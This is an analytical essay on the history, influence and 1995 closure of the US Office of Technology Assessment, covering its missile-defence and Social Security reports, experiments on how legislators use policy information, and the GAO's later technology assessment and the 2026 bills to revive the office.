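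The Office of Technology Assessment's *SDI* (1988) estimated that, on optimistic assumptions, the Pentagon could deploy the first phase of a missile defense system between 1995 and 2000, and that phase might destroy "anywhere from a few up to a modest fraction" of the warheads on attacking Soviet intercontinental missiles. The Pentagon did not expect the first phase to stop a full attack. The phase was meant to make Soviet planners less certain of what an attack would achieve.

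Officials argued that even a leaky defence could be valuable if its operators chose carefully what to defend. The analysts gave an example in which 2,000 warheads attack 1,000 targets, with one warhead aimed at each of 500 targets and three at each of the other 500. The defender has 1,000 interceptors that never miss. If it fires them at random, it stops half the warheads. Half of the targets facing one warhead survive, as do one in eight of those facing three, for a total of about 312.

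The defender can save more targets by first protecting those that face a single warhead. That takes 500 interceptors and saves 500 targets. The remaining 500 interceptors, used three per target, save another 166, so about 666 targets survive, more than twice as many as before. But this works only if the defender can tell warheads from decoys, and nobody had yet proved that the first-phase sensors could.

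The finding about software attracted at least as much attention. The analysts saw a significant probability that the system would "suffer a catastrophic failure", which they defined as losing at least 90% of its performance, the first time it was used in a war. Large software systems such as the long-distance telephone network had become dependable only after years of use and correction, but a missile defence would have to work the first time it faced a real attack. The report included Pentagon officials' reply that they could test the system adequately and that the armed forces already relied on weapons nobody had tested as complete systems.

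The office gave Congress a classified version in August 1987, but negotiations with the Pentagon over a public version lasted until the following spring. The Pentagon never agreed to release the last three chapters, on how an enemy might defeat the system. The office protested that this "stifles rational public debate." It published only the chapters' main conclusions, so readers outside the government could not check the analysis behind some of the most important findings.

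Keiper writes that the 1988 report gave Democrats in Congress "ammunition to scale back the program". That may be true, but people usually look for supporting evidence after they have chosen a side. Congress was also already holding back money before the report appeared. The analysts noted that the Pentagon's planned experiments would need budgets well above those Congress had approved in the programme's first four years. Carter's paper, the 1985 assessment, the programme's cost and the fear of an arms race may all have contributed to that caution, and there is no way to separate these causes. The effect on the office is clearer. Many Republicans resented the reports and remembered them when the office's funding came up for a vote in 1995.

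### Social Security computers and the cost of drugs

Other reports dealt with less partisan subjects. In 1994 the office examined a plan by the Social Security Administration, which pays federal pensions and disability benefits, to spend more than $1 billion on new computers over five years. The General Accounting Office had already pointed out several problems, and Congress wanted a second opinion. OTA's analysts thought the equipment was a sound choice but that the agency had not worked out how it would improve service to the public. Keiper reports that Congress used the office's options to save several hundred million dollars.

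This is the clearest claim that the office paid for itself. Even $200 million in savings would have funded the office at its 1995 budget for more than nine years. But Keiper does not explain how the savings were calculated, and the General Accounting Office's criticisms might have led Congress to cut the plan anyway.

Keiper calls the 1993 study of drug research a landmark that people have cited widely ever since, but he does not connect it to any law. Committees had worried about drug prices for more than 30 years before the study. Critics accused companies of profiting from research that taxpayers had funded, while the companies pointed to the cost and risk of bringing a drug to market. The analysts did not take a side, but they found that the National Institutes of Health and other federal health laboratories had no mechanism to protect the public's investment in drug development.

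### Why influence is hard to trace

Keiper links a few reports to particular laws, including the polygraph study and reports on workers who had lost their jobs, the trucking industry, military spending after the Cold War and preventive health care. These links are weaker evidence of influence than they seem, because committees chose the subjects and naturally asked for reports on matters they already intended to legislate on. Some of those laws might have passed in much the same form without the office.

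Looking only at laws can also hide successes. A former staff member told Keiper that inaction was sometimes "a salutary effect" of the office's work. If a report convinces a committee that a bill is a bad idea, the bill may never reach a vote, and a study of enacted laws would miss the report's effect.

Many reports probably had few readers in Congress. The office produced one-page summaries for members, and one representative asked whether these could be double-spaced. When a senator wanted them short enough for an index card, Gibbons replied, "only with very fine print". Keiper reports that most congressional staff said in surveys that the reports were useful, but he gives no figures. Their answers are encouraging, but a report can be useful to someone who has already decided what to do.

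The political scientist Bruce Bimber gave a more careful account in *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* (1996). Keiper quotes his conclusion that the office "did not swing votes or change public opinion in a visible way". Bimber thought the office mostly helped committees frame issues and decide what belonged on the agenda, often on obscure subjects. The Social Security study fits this description well, because the committee asked whether to buy some computers and the analysts also raised the question of what the computers were for.

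If Bimber is right, voting records are a poor place to look for the office's influence, because members vote only on choices that committees have already prepared. Influence could also take years to appear. According to Henry Kelly, a former analyst at the office, members of Congress searched for its 1993 reports on weapons of mass destruction after the anthrax attacks of 2001, when the office had been closed for six years.

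### An experiment with legislators

Historians cannot know what Congress would have done without a particular report. Experiments come closer to answering this kind of question, because a researcher can give information to randomly chosen officeholders and compare them with the rest.

Zelizer (2018), in *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?*, ran an experiment in an American state legislature that he does not name. He gives the details in his doctoral dissertation, *Legislating while Learning* (2018). The experiment involved 76 members of the lower house and 16 bills to help military veterans. Zelizer randomly selected four of the bills for each legislator. A staff member from the legislature's Veterans Caucus then explained those four in a private meeting, with a one-page report on each that covered the problem, the existing law, the proposed change and the cost. The caucus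 did not endorse any of the bills.

Zelizer measured how often legislators cosponsored a bill, which means publicly adding their names to it. They did so in 13.5% of cases after a briefing and 8.1% of cases without one. When he adjusted for differences between bills and between legislators, the gap was 5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 8.4), a relative increase of about 60%. The absolute effect was modest, with 304 briefings producing about 15 extra cosponsorships.

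One bill contained a serious drafting error, and the briefings on it were critical. Among legislators who had not heard about the error, 93% later voted for the bill. Support was 17 points lower among those who had. This suggests that the briefings did more than promote the bills they covered. However, the result comes from a single bill that Zelizer picked out afterwards. The sponsor had also corrected the error before the vote, so some legislators may have acted on outdated advice.

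The briefings had the most effect on legislators who often cosponsored other bills by the same sponsor, and little or none on those who rarely did, so better information made the two groups behave less alike.

Zelizer doubts that a one-page report would change a US senator's mind about a famous and divisive law, and the setting of his experiment was unusually favourable to expert influence. The legislators had few staff and no committee on veterans' issues, and none of the state's 579 registered lobbyists represented veterans. Only six of the 16 bills reached a vote, and five of those passed without opposition, so the experiment provides little evidence about contested votes.

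### Does it matter who gives the advice?

*The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) describes a later experiment in a southern state legislature. Some legislators heard about veterans' bills from a caucus staff member, and others heard the same information from a disabled veteran who campaigned on these issues and knew many of the legislators. The staff member's briefings raised cosponsorship by about 4 points, but the campaigner's had no detectable effect, even though he met 22 of the 24 legislators on his list.

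Camp and colleagues also ran three experiments in a northern state with professional lobbyists for colleges and universities. The lobbyists sent legislators information about education funding, mostly by email, and the researchers checked whether the legislators then supported it on Twitter. The information made no measurable difference in any of the three experiments.

These results support the original case for OTA as a disinterested adviser. But the direct comparison involved one staff member and one campaigner, each with fewer than 30 legislators to meet. The staff member may have been better at explaining bills than the campaigner. An email from a lobbyist is also easier to ignore than a visit.

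### Mayors, voters and prior beliefs

The largest of these studies, *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021), involved 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. In its first experiment, mayors were willing to pay to learn the results of policy evaluations, and they changed their beliefs when they learned them. They valued studies with larger samples more, which suggests that they cared about the quality of the evidence.

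The second experiment tested whether research could change policy. The researchers invited some mayors to a session on letters that remind people to pay their taxes, a cheap method that had worked elsewhere. According to Columbia Business School, where one of the researchers worked, they checked 15 to 24 months later whether the municipalities were using the letters. Learning about the research had raised the probability by 10 percentage points, a relative increase of about a third. If both figures describe the same effect, roughly 30% of municipalities would have used the letters without learning about the research.

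This is better evidence of a change in policy than cosponsorship, which requires very little of a legislator. But a mayor can send letters without persuading hundreds of colleagues, and most mayors would like to collect more tax. OTA usually worked on problems that had no such simple, proven solution.

Information can also change votes in a legislature, at least when it concerns the voters. Butler and Nickerson, in *Can learning constituency opinion affect how legislators vote?*, surveyed 10,690 people in New Mexico about the governor's spending proposals in 2008. They gave a random half of the state's legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely than the others to vote as their constituents wished. Legislators have an obvious reason to use this kind of information, since constituents decide whether to re-elect them, but that reason doesn't apply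 to a technical report on missile software.

Evidence may have less effect when it contradicts what a politician already believes. Baekgaard and colleagues tested this in *The Role of Evidence in Politics* (2019), using survey experiments on 954 Danish politicians, and found that existing attitudes biased how the politicians interpreted information. More evidence made them rely on their attitudes even more, although the researchers had expected it to reduce the bias. If members of Congress reason the same way, a 900-page report on missile defence was unlikely to convert many of the president's supporters, however good the analysis.

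### From a briefing to an office

Each of these experiments tested a single piece of information over months or, at most, about two years. OTA spent two decades building relationships with committees, and its analysts often helped shape a bill before other members had heard of it. No experiment has tested that kind of work, and one would be difficult to run because Congress cannot randomly give some committees an expert office and deny it to others.

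Zelizer did find a rough substitute. The state legislature in his first experiment once had a joint committee on veterans' affairs, which held hearings and worked with the state's veterans' department. The legislature abolished it in a reorganisation prompted by the cost of other committees. The typical member of the lower house cosponsored 12.5% of veterans' bills in the last two-year assembly before the committee was abolished, and 4.7% in the next. In the upper house, the share fell from 15.9% to 10.5%. Support for other bills did not show the same decline.

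Zelizer's preferred explanation is that legislators became reluctant to take a position on veterans' bills after losing their main source of information about them. He warns that other changes in politics or the legislature's agenda could have had the same effect. The committee's members were also legislators who could promote bills themselves, unlike OTA's analysts.

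## Why did Congress close the office in 1995?

Congress stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment during a drive to cut its own costs. In November 1994 the Republicans won both chambers for the first time in forty years on a promise to shrink the government, and they wanted to start with the legislature. In December, Republican senators endorsed changes to Congress's budget that aimed to cut $200 million, as Senator Pete Domenici recalled in the Congressional Record (1995). By June 1995 Republican senators were on record in favour of eliminating the office, according to *Office of Technology Assessment Survives First Vote* (1995), a bulletin from the American Institute of Physics. Connie Mack, the Florida Republican who chaired the Senate subcommittee on the legislative budget, had made clear that he meant to abolish the office, though the Senate had not yet debated it.

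### Three votes in the House

On 21 June, Ron Packard, a California Republican, brought the House a bill that gave the office no money. Vic Fazio, a California Democrat, proposed restoring $18.6 million. Amo Houghton, a New York Republican who chaired the office's board, offered a substitute that would provide $15 million and move the office's work into the Congressional Research Service, part of the Library of Congress. The House chose Houghton's version over Fazio's by 228 votes to 201, but it still had to vote on whether to adopt it.

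The attempt to save the office then failed by 213 votes to 214, causing an uproar in the chamber. In the Congressional Record (1995), David Bonior, a Michigan Democrat, protests that two members of his party were at the front with their voting cards out when the presiding member closed the vote.

The next morning Dick Armey, the Republican majority leader, defended the presiding member. He had watched the videotape and said, according to the Congressional Record, that the vote had lasted 17 minutes and 10 seconds and that the two Democrats had arrived after the announcement. A Republican who wanted to vote no arrived seconds later. If all three had voted, the count would have been 215 to 215, and a tie defeats an amendment. But some Republicans also felt that their victory "had been snatched from them", and Armey offered to hold the vote again.

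On 22 June the House passed the rescue amendment by 220 votes to 204, although Packard warned members that the Speaker, Newt Gingrich, "very strongly does not support this amendment". The Congressional Research Service's 2020 history of the office says that the transfer did not pass, but the roll call in the Congressional Record's *Legislative Branch Appropriations Act, 1996* (1995) shows that it did. Counted by party, 189 Democrats and 31 Republicans voted in favour, and 198 Republicans, five Democrats and one independent voted against. Only about one in seven of the House Republicans who voted wanted to keep the office, compared with nearly half who had supported creating it in 1972.

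### The Senate and the final bill

Ernest Hollings, a South Carolina Democrat who had sat on the office's first board, led its defence in the Senate. He lost narrowly in the Appropriations Committee and believed he would have won with the proxies of absent members. On 20 July he tried again on the Senate floor with an amendment that would have given the office $15 million and asked for a plan to merge it with the GAO and the Government Printing Office by 2002. The Senate voted 54 to 45 to table the amendment, which killed it. According to AIP's *Senate Votes to Terminate OTA* (1995), all but one of the Republicans likely to negotiate the final bill seemed opposed to keeping the office.

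The negotiators dropped the House's $15 million on 27 July, according to AIP's *Recent Developments and Updates* (1995). After that, members could save the office only by voting down Congress's entire budget. The House accepted the agreement by 305 votes to 101, according to Voteview, a database of congressional votes. The office closed on 29 September 1995.

### How much did Congress save?

Packard told the House that anyone serious about balancing the budget had to start with Congress itself. The office cost about $22 million a year, roughly 1% of what Congress spent on its own operations and agencies. Packard said his spending bill made up 0.12% of the federal budget, which would put the office's share at about $1 in every $65,000.

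The House could have kept the office without breaking its spending limit. Packard's bill was about $27 million below the ceiling, more than the office's budget. The Senate had less room, because its bill was $38 million below the limit on new commitments but less than $500,000 below the limit on money paid out during the year. The final agreement set aside $6,115,000 for the shutdown, including severance pay, according to the Congressional Record. Closure therefore saved about $9 million in the first year compared with Houghton's $15 million version.

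Defenders replied that the office had saved much more than it cost. Patrick Kennedy, a Rhode Island Democrat, and James Walsh, a New York Republican, credited the office's study of Social Security computers with saving $368 million, without mentioning the GAO's part in that case.

The sum was too small to explain the decision, but closing an agency had symbolic value. Packard called the bill important "in a symbolic sense", because Congress was accepting the restraint it meant to impose on everyone else. The same bill cut the GAO by $56 million, which saved far more, but a closed agency is easier to show voters than one that has shrunk by an eighth. The Los Angeles Times' *Congress' Own 'Think Tank' Falls Victim to Cuts by GOP* described OTA as the first of several agencies that congressional Republicans wanted to eliminate.

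The rescue plans also turned other agencies that served Congress into rivals. Houghton's plan took $16.6 million from the Library of Congress, and the Librarian, James Billington, telephoned Packard twice within 24 hours to urge its defeat. Packard warned that the library would lose 306 employees and do a quarter less cataloguing. Fazio promised to make up the library's loss in the final negotiations, but members were still being asked to take money from a library they all knew for an office many of them had never used. Hollings spared the library and took most of the money for his plan from the GAO. Mack could then object that the GAO was already losing $68 million under the Senate's bill.

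### Could other agencies do the work?

Packard said the office had done a good job but other agencies could do the same work. The CRS and the GAO had staff who worked on science, and Congress could buy further studies from the National Academy of Sciences or private contractors. In the Senate, Mack held up an OTA report on estimates of national health spending and said it had very little to do with technology.

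David Skaggs, a Colorado Democrat, replied that the other agencies had no spare capacity. The bill that gave them the office's work held the CRS's budget level and cut the GAO's. After the closure, Charles Bowsher, the head of the GAO, told the Los Angeles Times that his agency, which had employed at least 5,300 people for 20 years, was down to 3,500. He said it could take over some of the work, but for most of the high-technology reports "we obviously don't have the expertise". Angela Evans of the CRS said that her agency could not duplicate the office either.

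The people running shrinking agencies had a reason to say they were overworked, but they also had a reason to claim the office's work and ask for its money, and they did not. Mack's example is a fairer criticism, since an office that studies the effects of technology can easily drift into subjects that others already cover. The board could have corrected that by approving fewer such studies.

### Late reports and a missing one

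Packard complained that some reports had arrived too late to be of any value. The full assessments were slow. Kennedy asked the critics, "Do you want it fast, or do you want it right?" This was a weak reply, because a correct report does not help with a vote that has already taken place.

In September 1994 Michael Oxley, an Ohio Republican on the board, asked the office what it would cost telephone companies to keep new equipment open to legal wiretaps. The industry and the FBI disagreed widely about the figure. Oxley had preliminary results by the following June and expected the final report in July. Fazio suggested that the new majority reform the office if it wanted something different. But the new House leaders had promised votes on their main programme within 100 days of taking over, and even Oxley's study took longer than that.

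Packard and Mack also criticised the office for never reporting on the superconducting super collider, a giant particle accelerator in Texas that Congress cancelled in 1993 after spending about $2 billion on it. Packard told the House that the office had refused to study the project, but Hollings said in the Congressional Record that the office could act only when a committee asked, and that the chairs already favoured the collider and "did not want that study".

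Neither man offered evidence, and Hollings overlooked that the board or the director could also have requested a study. Still, his explanation is plausible, because a chair who wants to build something has little reason to commission a report that might stop it, and a director who depends on the chairs for work has little reason to insist on one.

### Was the office too liberal?

Many conservatives thought the office was biased. They remembered its reports on missile defence, and its own reviewers had found in 1993 that few reports offered an option for a smaller federal role. But Packard and Mack did not rely on this argument in the debates, and Packard called the office's staff "good, solid professionals".

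Several conservatives also defended the office. Curt Weldon, a Pennsylvania Republican who chaired the House subcommittee on military research, said that his subcommittee had just added $800 million for missile defence. He said that much of the case for the increase came from OTA's studies, including one on the global spread of missiles. Senator Orrin Hatch, who had asked for an ethics investigation over the 1984 missile defence paper, cosponsored Hollings's amendment. Henry Hyde, a prominent conservative from Illinois, supported Houghton's.

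The GAO received much harsher criticism in the same debate. Doug Bereuter, a Nebraska Republican who voted to save OTA, said that the GAO had neglected his party's requests and that its work was "increasingly shoddy". Congress cut the GAO's budget by more than twice OTA's entire budget but left it $393 million, probably because Congress could not do without its audits. Distrust of OTA may well have influenced some Republicans who did not speak. The party split in the House is consistent with that, but equally consistent with members following a Speaker who had made his wishes known.

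### Asking scientists directly

Gingrich thought members of Congress should talk to scientists themselves instead of relying on an office to do it for them. Mack made a similar argument in the Senate, saying that Congress could "turn to America and ask them for information" and did not need to spend $23 million a year on it.

A member of Congress who talks to a scientist instead of reading a long report can ask follow-up questions and get an answer the same day. But the member has to know whom to call and whether to believe them. Houghton counted only three scientists in the House. Roger Herdman, the office's last director, told the Los Angeles Times that many people advise Congress, "but these are people with agendas", and he worried that Congress would have no way of sorting through what they said. Senator Bartlett had made the same complaint in 1963. Some of the particle physicists a member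 might have called about the super collider were probably hoping to use it.

Members could already call scientists while the office existed, and many did. Gingrich's proposal therefore gave Congress nothing new and removed the people who could compare one scientist's answer with another's.

### Why so few members fought for it

Committee chairs could order studies but ordinary members could not, and for 40 years every chair in the House had been a Democrat. Most of the Republicans who voted in 1995 had therefore never ordered one, and the newest had joined Congress only that January.

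The debate suggests that this mattered. Eight Republicans defended the office in the House, and at least six of them chaired a committee or subcommittee or sat on the office's board. But chairs speak more often than other members on almost everything, so this evidence is weaker than it looks. Houghton conceded that the office did not affect many members "back in our districts", so few of them would hear from angry voters if it closed. Democrats could be indifferent too. Harry Reid of Nevada called the office "a luxury", and the final negotiators agreed with him, according to *House, Senate Agree to Kill Technology Office* (1995), from the newsletter of COSSA, an association of social scientists.

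The political scientist Bruce Bimber traces this weakness to the office's neutrality. An adviser who serves one leader can earn protection by helping that leader win. OTA served two parties and dozens of committees with competing interests, so it was safest not to take sides. Both parties trusted it as a result, but no party or faction needed its help to win political fights, so none was willing to give up much to keep it.

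The final House vote supports Bimber's argument. In June, 220 members voted to rescue the office, but only 101 voted against the September agreement that closed it, so at least 119 of its supporters did not oppose the closure. They had good reasons, since the agreement also funded the rest of Congress, but they were not committed to saving the office.

Erica Goldman offers a simpler explanation in *Demand is the Hard Part*, which she wrote for the Federation of American Scientists in October 2026 as members of Congress prepared a new bill to revive the office. She argues that OTA closed "because of a lack of demand", since too few members ever used it. She draws on research by David Cash, William Clark and colleagues, who found that advice influences decisions only if it is technically sound (credible), comes from a process that the people affected consider fair (legitimate), and answers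 a question the decision-maker has at that moment (salient). Goldman thinks OTA's advice was credible and legitimate but never salient.

"Never" seems too strong, because committees requested most of the office's studies and Oxley clearly wanted an answer about wiretaps. Goldman is more convincing about how many people used the office's work than about how valuable it was to them.

Members who had used the office's work did not always support it either. Robert Walker, a Pennsylvania Republican, had signed a letter with three colleagues saying that the office's report *Safe Skies for Tomorrow* had led to a 1988 law on aviation safety research. By 1995 he chaired the House science committee and could order as many studies as the board would approve, but he voted against the office all three times. If Goldman is right, a new office should find more users. Walker's votes suggest that it would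 also need some who valued it enough to defy their party's leaders to keep it.

### Depending on the people it advised

The office was independent of the president, so it relied on Congress for a new budget every year. Congress could therefore close it without finding fault with its work, and most of the people who closed it praised that work or said little about it.

The vote was also close. If five of the 54 senators who voted to table Hollings's amendment had voted the other way, both chambers would have been on record in favour of keeping the office, and the negotiators would have found it hard to drop. A different way of paying for the rescue might have changed those votes. Bimber and Goldman explain why the office was easy to close, but the weaknesses they describe were at least a decade old by 1995, and earlier Congresses had funded the office every year.

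An office like OTA can try to protect itself, but each method has a drawback. It can answer quick questions from every member, as the Congressional Research Service does, but that leaves less time for long studies. It can help one party, but then it risks closure when the other wins. Congress could also guarantee the office's budget for several years at a time, which would make it safer to publish unwelcome findings but would give the office less reason to study what members wanted to know. Keeping board members' aides off the staff made OTA's reports more trustworthy, but it also meant that senators no longer had their own people there to protect.

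## What has Congress used since, and why has the office not returned?

Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment by ending its funding, but it never repealed the Technology Assessment Act of 1972. The office therefore still exists in law, with all its old powers and duties but no staff. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress could reopen it by funding it again. Congressional leaders would then have to appoint a new board, which would choose a director, and the advisory council would also need new members.

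Members of Congress have tried repeatedly since 2004 to restore the office's funding, and every attempt has failed. Meanwhile, Congress has built up a substitute inside the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which makes a revival seem less urgent.

### Technology assessment at the GAO

The GAO ran a pilot project in technology assessment in 2002. Congress kept asking for more, and by the end of 2019 the agency had produced 16 assessments, or fewer than one a year. OTA had published 20 to 30 reports a year, though some were short.

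In 2019, on instructions from Congress, the GAO created a team called Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics. The GAO announced plans to increase the team from 49 analysts to 140, slightly more than the 131 OTA had in 1992. But besides assessing technologies, the team's staff write guides to managing complex projects, oversee federal science programmes and help auditors analyse data, according to the GAO's *Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics (STAA)*. So even at full size, the team would probably produce fewer assessments than OTA did.

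Tim Persons, then the GAO's chief scientist, defended the team in The Hill, a newspaper that covers Congress. He mentioned training for congressional staff on blockchain and experimental software for overseeing federal programmes. He also welcomed another writer's remark that the GAO had returned $158 for every dollar of its budget. That figure covers the whole agency, which mostly does audits, so it does not show what an assessment of a new technology is worth.

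The GAO's *AI Agents* (2025) is a two-page document on AI systems that can carry out complex tasks on their own. It explains why the subject matters, summarises the main points and lists questions for policymakers to consider, such as how agents might affect jobs. OTA would have tried to answer that question in an assessment and then set out what Congress could do about it. OTA also wrote very short summaries for members, but each was based on a full report. Readers of *AI Agents* who want more have to turn to separate GAO reports on related subjects, including one on how companies train and deploy generative AI.

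The GAO's longer assessments resemble OTA's more closely, and some include policy options. Other GAO reports follow its auditing tradition. For *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which examined AI in small business contracting and research, GAO analysts reviewed the literature and consulted a panel of experts, much as OTA would have done. They then recommended that the Small Business Administration adopt policies to make sure it reports its uses of AI every year, which it was already required to do but had not done consistently. Such a recommendation helps Congress enforce an existing rule, but it is less useful to a legislator who wants to know what a new rule should require.

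The GAO as a whole is also shrinking. In April 2026 it asked for $860 million for fiscal 2027, an increase of 5.9%. But it expected to employ the equivalent of 3,210 full-time staff, 10.2% fewer than at the end of fiscal 2024. The GAO had about 3,500 people when its head, Charles Bowsher, said after OTA's closure that it lacked the expertise to replace OTA. It has hired scientists since then, but it is now smaller and still has to do all its audits.

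### The 2019 review

In 2018 Congress told the Congressional Research Service to commission a study of whether Congress needed a separate body to advise it on science and technology, and whether such a body would duplicate existing services. The National Academy of Public Administration, which studies how government agencies work, carried out the review and published it in 2019.

The reviewers found four gaps in what the CRS and the GAO offered. Takano (2024), a California Democrat who has led the recent attempts to revive OTA, listed them in testimony to House appropriators. Congress needed more help finding outside experts, more people to consult informally, more short and medium-length reports, and more "horizon scanning", or looking for developments that may become important later. The list does not include long assessments, the work OTA was best known for, so an office that took two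 years over each report would have filled few of these gaps.

The review recommended strengthening both existing agencies and creating a small Office of the Congressional Science and Technology Advisor, along with a council to coordinate the work. The reviewers did not evaluate whether to reopen OTA, on the grounds that Congress had been building up technology assessment at the GAO since 2002. This is a weak reason, because Congress had asked about a separate body, and OTA was the obvious example. The review is therefore not evidence against reviving OTA, although it helped the GAO's case for more money.

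Takano told the appropriators in 2024 that Congress had acted on only one part of the advice, increasing funding for science and technology work at the CRS and the GAO. By March 2025 the GAO was listing horizon scanning and connecting Congress with outside experts among its services, so it had at least begun to work on two of the four gaps.

### The revival votes

The House voted down attempts to revive the office or its work by 115 votes to 252 in 2004, 164 to 248 in 2014, 191 to 236 in 2017 and 195 to 217 in 2018. Support rose from 31% to 47% of votes cast. The 2018 attempt would have passed if 12 opponents had voted for it.

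Republicans controlled the House during all four votes. After Democrats won it in the 2018 elections, they proposed $6 million for the office (Cahlink, 2019, *Democrats may revive think tank that Gingrich killed*). The House version of the bill to fund Congress for fiscal 2020 included the money, but the final law, which also had to pass a Republican Senate, did not. The sum was less than a fifth of OTA's last full budget after adjusting for inflation, so a revived office would have been much smaller.

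Takano, Beyer and colleagues (2025) asked again for $6 million for fiscal 2026. They reminded appropriators that an earlier request had passed in committee by voice vote, which does not record how each member voted. Congress then left that money out of the final law too. Committees do not usually settle bitterly contested questions by voice vote, so the opposition was probably not intense. But the supporters did not insist on the money when the final bill was negotiated, just as most of OTA's supporters had accepted the agreement that closed it in 1995.

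Party control explains only some of this history. Democrats controlled both chambers from 2007 to 2011 and from 2021 to 2023 without reopening the office. It seems more likely that many members would like the office back but few consider it a priority, and that the GAO's growing team gave them a reason to put off the decision.

### The proposals of 2026

On 29 October 2026 Takano introduced a bill, H.R. 10946, to bring back OTA as the Congressional Office of Technology. Three Democrats and one Republican, Jay Obernolte of California, joined him. In the sponsors' announcement, Takano said that Congress "cannot continue flying blind into the future" (Rep. Don Beyer, *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition*, 2026).

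In July, the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which Congress created, published two other proposals that would build on the existing agencies instead. The *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026* would write the GAO's science team into law. The *Tech CONNECT Act of 2026* would create the science adviser's office that the 2019 review recommended. Both are drafts for members of Congress to introduce.

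| | H.R. 10946 | Tech FUTURES draft | Tech CONNECT draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Report on important trends in science and technology; answer questions from Congress | Assess technologies, scan for future trends and advise committees and members, as part of the GAO | Teach and advise committees and members; help committees hire experts |
| Speed | Answers within two weeks | No deadline | No deadline for answers; monthly briefings |
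| Staff | May include scientists and engineers on leave from other jobs for up to a year | The GAO's science team, with fellows for up to two years | An adviser and a deputy from the CRS and the GAO, plus staff the adviser hires |
| Money | No amount given | $13.4 million a year for about ten years, if Congress appropriates it | No amount given |

*Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway* (Will, 2026) describes the two-week deadline in H.R. 10946. The deadline responds directly to the old complaint about late reports. Will also reports that the office's supporters most recently asked for $6 million.

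By a rough calculation, the deadline and the budget might conflict. If each of the 535 voting members of Congress asked one question a year, the office would receive about 20 every two weeks. The GAO's planned budget for 2027, including $50 million from sources other than its appropriation, comes to about $283,000 for each full-time position. At that rate, $6 million would pay for 21 people. If each question took one person two weeks, almost the entire staff would be answering questions, leaving hardly anybody to write a long assessment.

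Producing advice quickly can also make it less credible and less fair. Erica Goldman, writing for the Federation of American Scientists, cites a 2003 study by David Cash, William Clark and colleagues, who found that most efforts to make advice more timely, more credible or fairer achieve that aim but weaken the other two qualities. An analyst with two weeks can summarise published work but has no time to assemble a panel of people who disagree and let them criticise several drafts, which was how OTA earned much of its credibility.

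Takano's *Office of Technology Assessment Improvement and Enhancement Act* (2023), the predecessor of the current bill, had no fixed deadline. To speed up advice, it would have let staff use what they already knew to brief members and comment on draft bills without the board's approval. Full studies would still have needed the board's approval. The bill would also have let any member of Congress request a study, a power that belonged mainly to committee chairs in OTA's time, and given the leaders of both parties a joint role in appointing the board.

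One clause required the office to carry out equal numbers of studies for members of each party, as far as practicable. This would protect the minority, but it could lead the office to turn down a good request from one party because the other had asked for fewer studies.

### What the two drafts would change

The Tech FUTURES draft would allow any member to ask the GAO's team for help. At the start of each new Congress, the team would have to tell every member which subjects it could analyse. This is an easy way to find more users, and OTA might have had more defenders in 1995 if it had done the same. The head of the GAO would also have to give the team "complete research independence".

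In its summary of the draft, the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology writes that the bill "would appropriate" $13.4 million a year. The text of the draft only authorises that amount, so Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate law each year. The difference matters because OTA itself has had legal authority but no money since 1995.

It is also unclear whether the $13.4 million is meant to cover the whole team or to add to what the GAO already spends on it. At the GAO's average cost per person, the money would pay for about 47 people, roughly the team's original size and a third of the size the GAO planned.

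Under the Tech CONNECT draft, the Speaker of the House and the president pro tempore of the Senate would appoint the adviser for five years, from a list of three people from the CRS and three from the GAO. Both normally belong to the majority party in their chamber, so a party that controlled both chambers could choose the adviser alone. Either chamber could also dismiss the adviser by passing a resolution, and an adviser who expected dismissal over an unwelcome finding might well not publish it. OTA's director had better protection because he answered to a board split evenly between the parties.

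The adviser would hold monthly briefings "with contributions from leaders in technology industries". Members would learn something from the briefings, but these leaders would have a stake in the laws Congress was considering.

Both drafts still contain mistakes. For example, the Tech CONNECT draft gives congressional leaders 90 days to carry out the paragraph on removing the adviser, but the deadline was clearly meant for the paragraph on appointing one.

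### Build up the GAO or start again?

The GAO already has a team, and Congress would not have to wait for it to earn a reputation. Goldman estimates that OTA took most of a decade to win the trust of both parties. The GAO also conducts audits that Congress cannot easily do without, which probably helped it survive the cuts of 1995 and gives its scientists some protection.

That protection is limited, because the scientists have to compete with the auditors for money. CSRL's *Cuts to GAO, Library of Congress underscore the need*, from an advocacy group that favours a separate office, reports that when a proposed cut threatened about 2,200 jobs at the GAO, officials feared that technology assessment might disappear. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Recommendations to Strengthen GAO's Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics Program* proposes giving the team its own budget line,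 and the Tech FUTURES draft would require the GAO to list the team's costs separately when it asks for money. Congress could then see whether the GAO was neglecting the team, but it could also delete a separate line more easily, as it did with OTA's.

Supporters of a separate office argue that neither existing agency has the right remit. The Federation of American Scientists' *FAS Supports the Congressional Office of Technology Improvement and Enhancement Act* (2026) describes the GAO as mainly an evaluator of existing programmes and the CRS as a source of quick information on every subject before Congress. The new office would offer both fast answers and deeper studies of technology. This description leaves out the GAO's science team, which already assesses new technologies and sets out policy options, but the federation is right that this work is a small part of what the GAO does.

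Moran (2026), in *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, makes the simpler argument that Congress needs a source of information other than the industry. Six of the largest technology companies together employ about 357 lobbyists, or one for every 1.5 members of Congress. A larger team at the GAO could meet that need as well as a new office could.

A better reason for a separate office is its bipartisan board, which the GAO's team lacks and which makes it harder for either party to dismiss a study as partisan. The head of the GAO might also hesitate to publish an assessment that would anger a powerful committee, since the committee could retaliate against the agency's audits. In 1970, Lester Jayson had a similar worry about the service he ran.

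These advantages matter most for long studies of contested subjects, such as OTA's reports on missile defence, and much less for factual questions that need answers within two weeks. The CRS and the GAO could answer those questions if Congress paid for more staff. A separate office with $6 million would probably spend most of its time on them. If Congress wants the long studies back, it will probably have to spend closer to OTA's last full budget, about $33 million in 2019 dollars.

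### After the November elections

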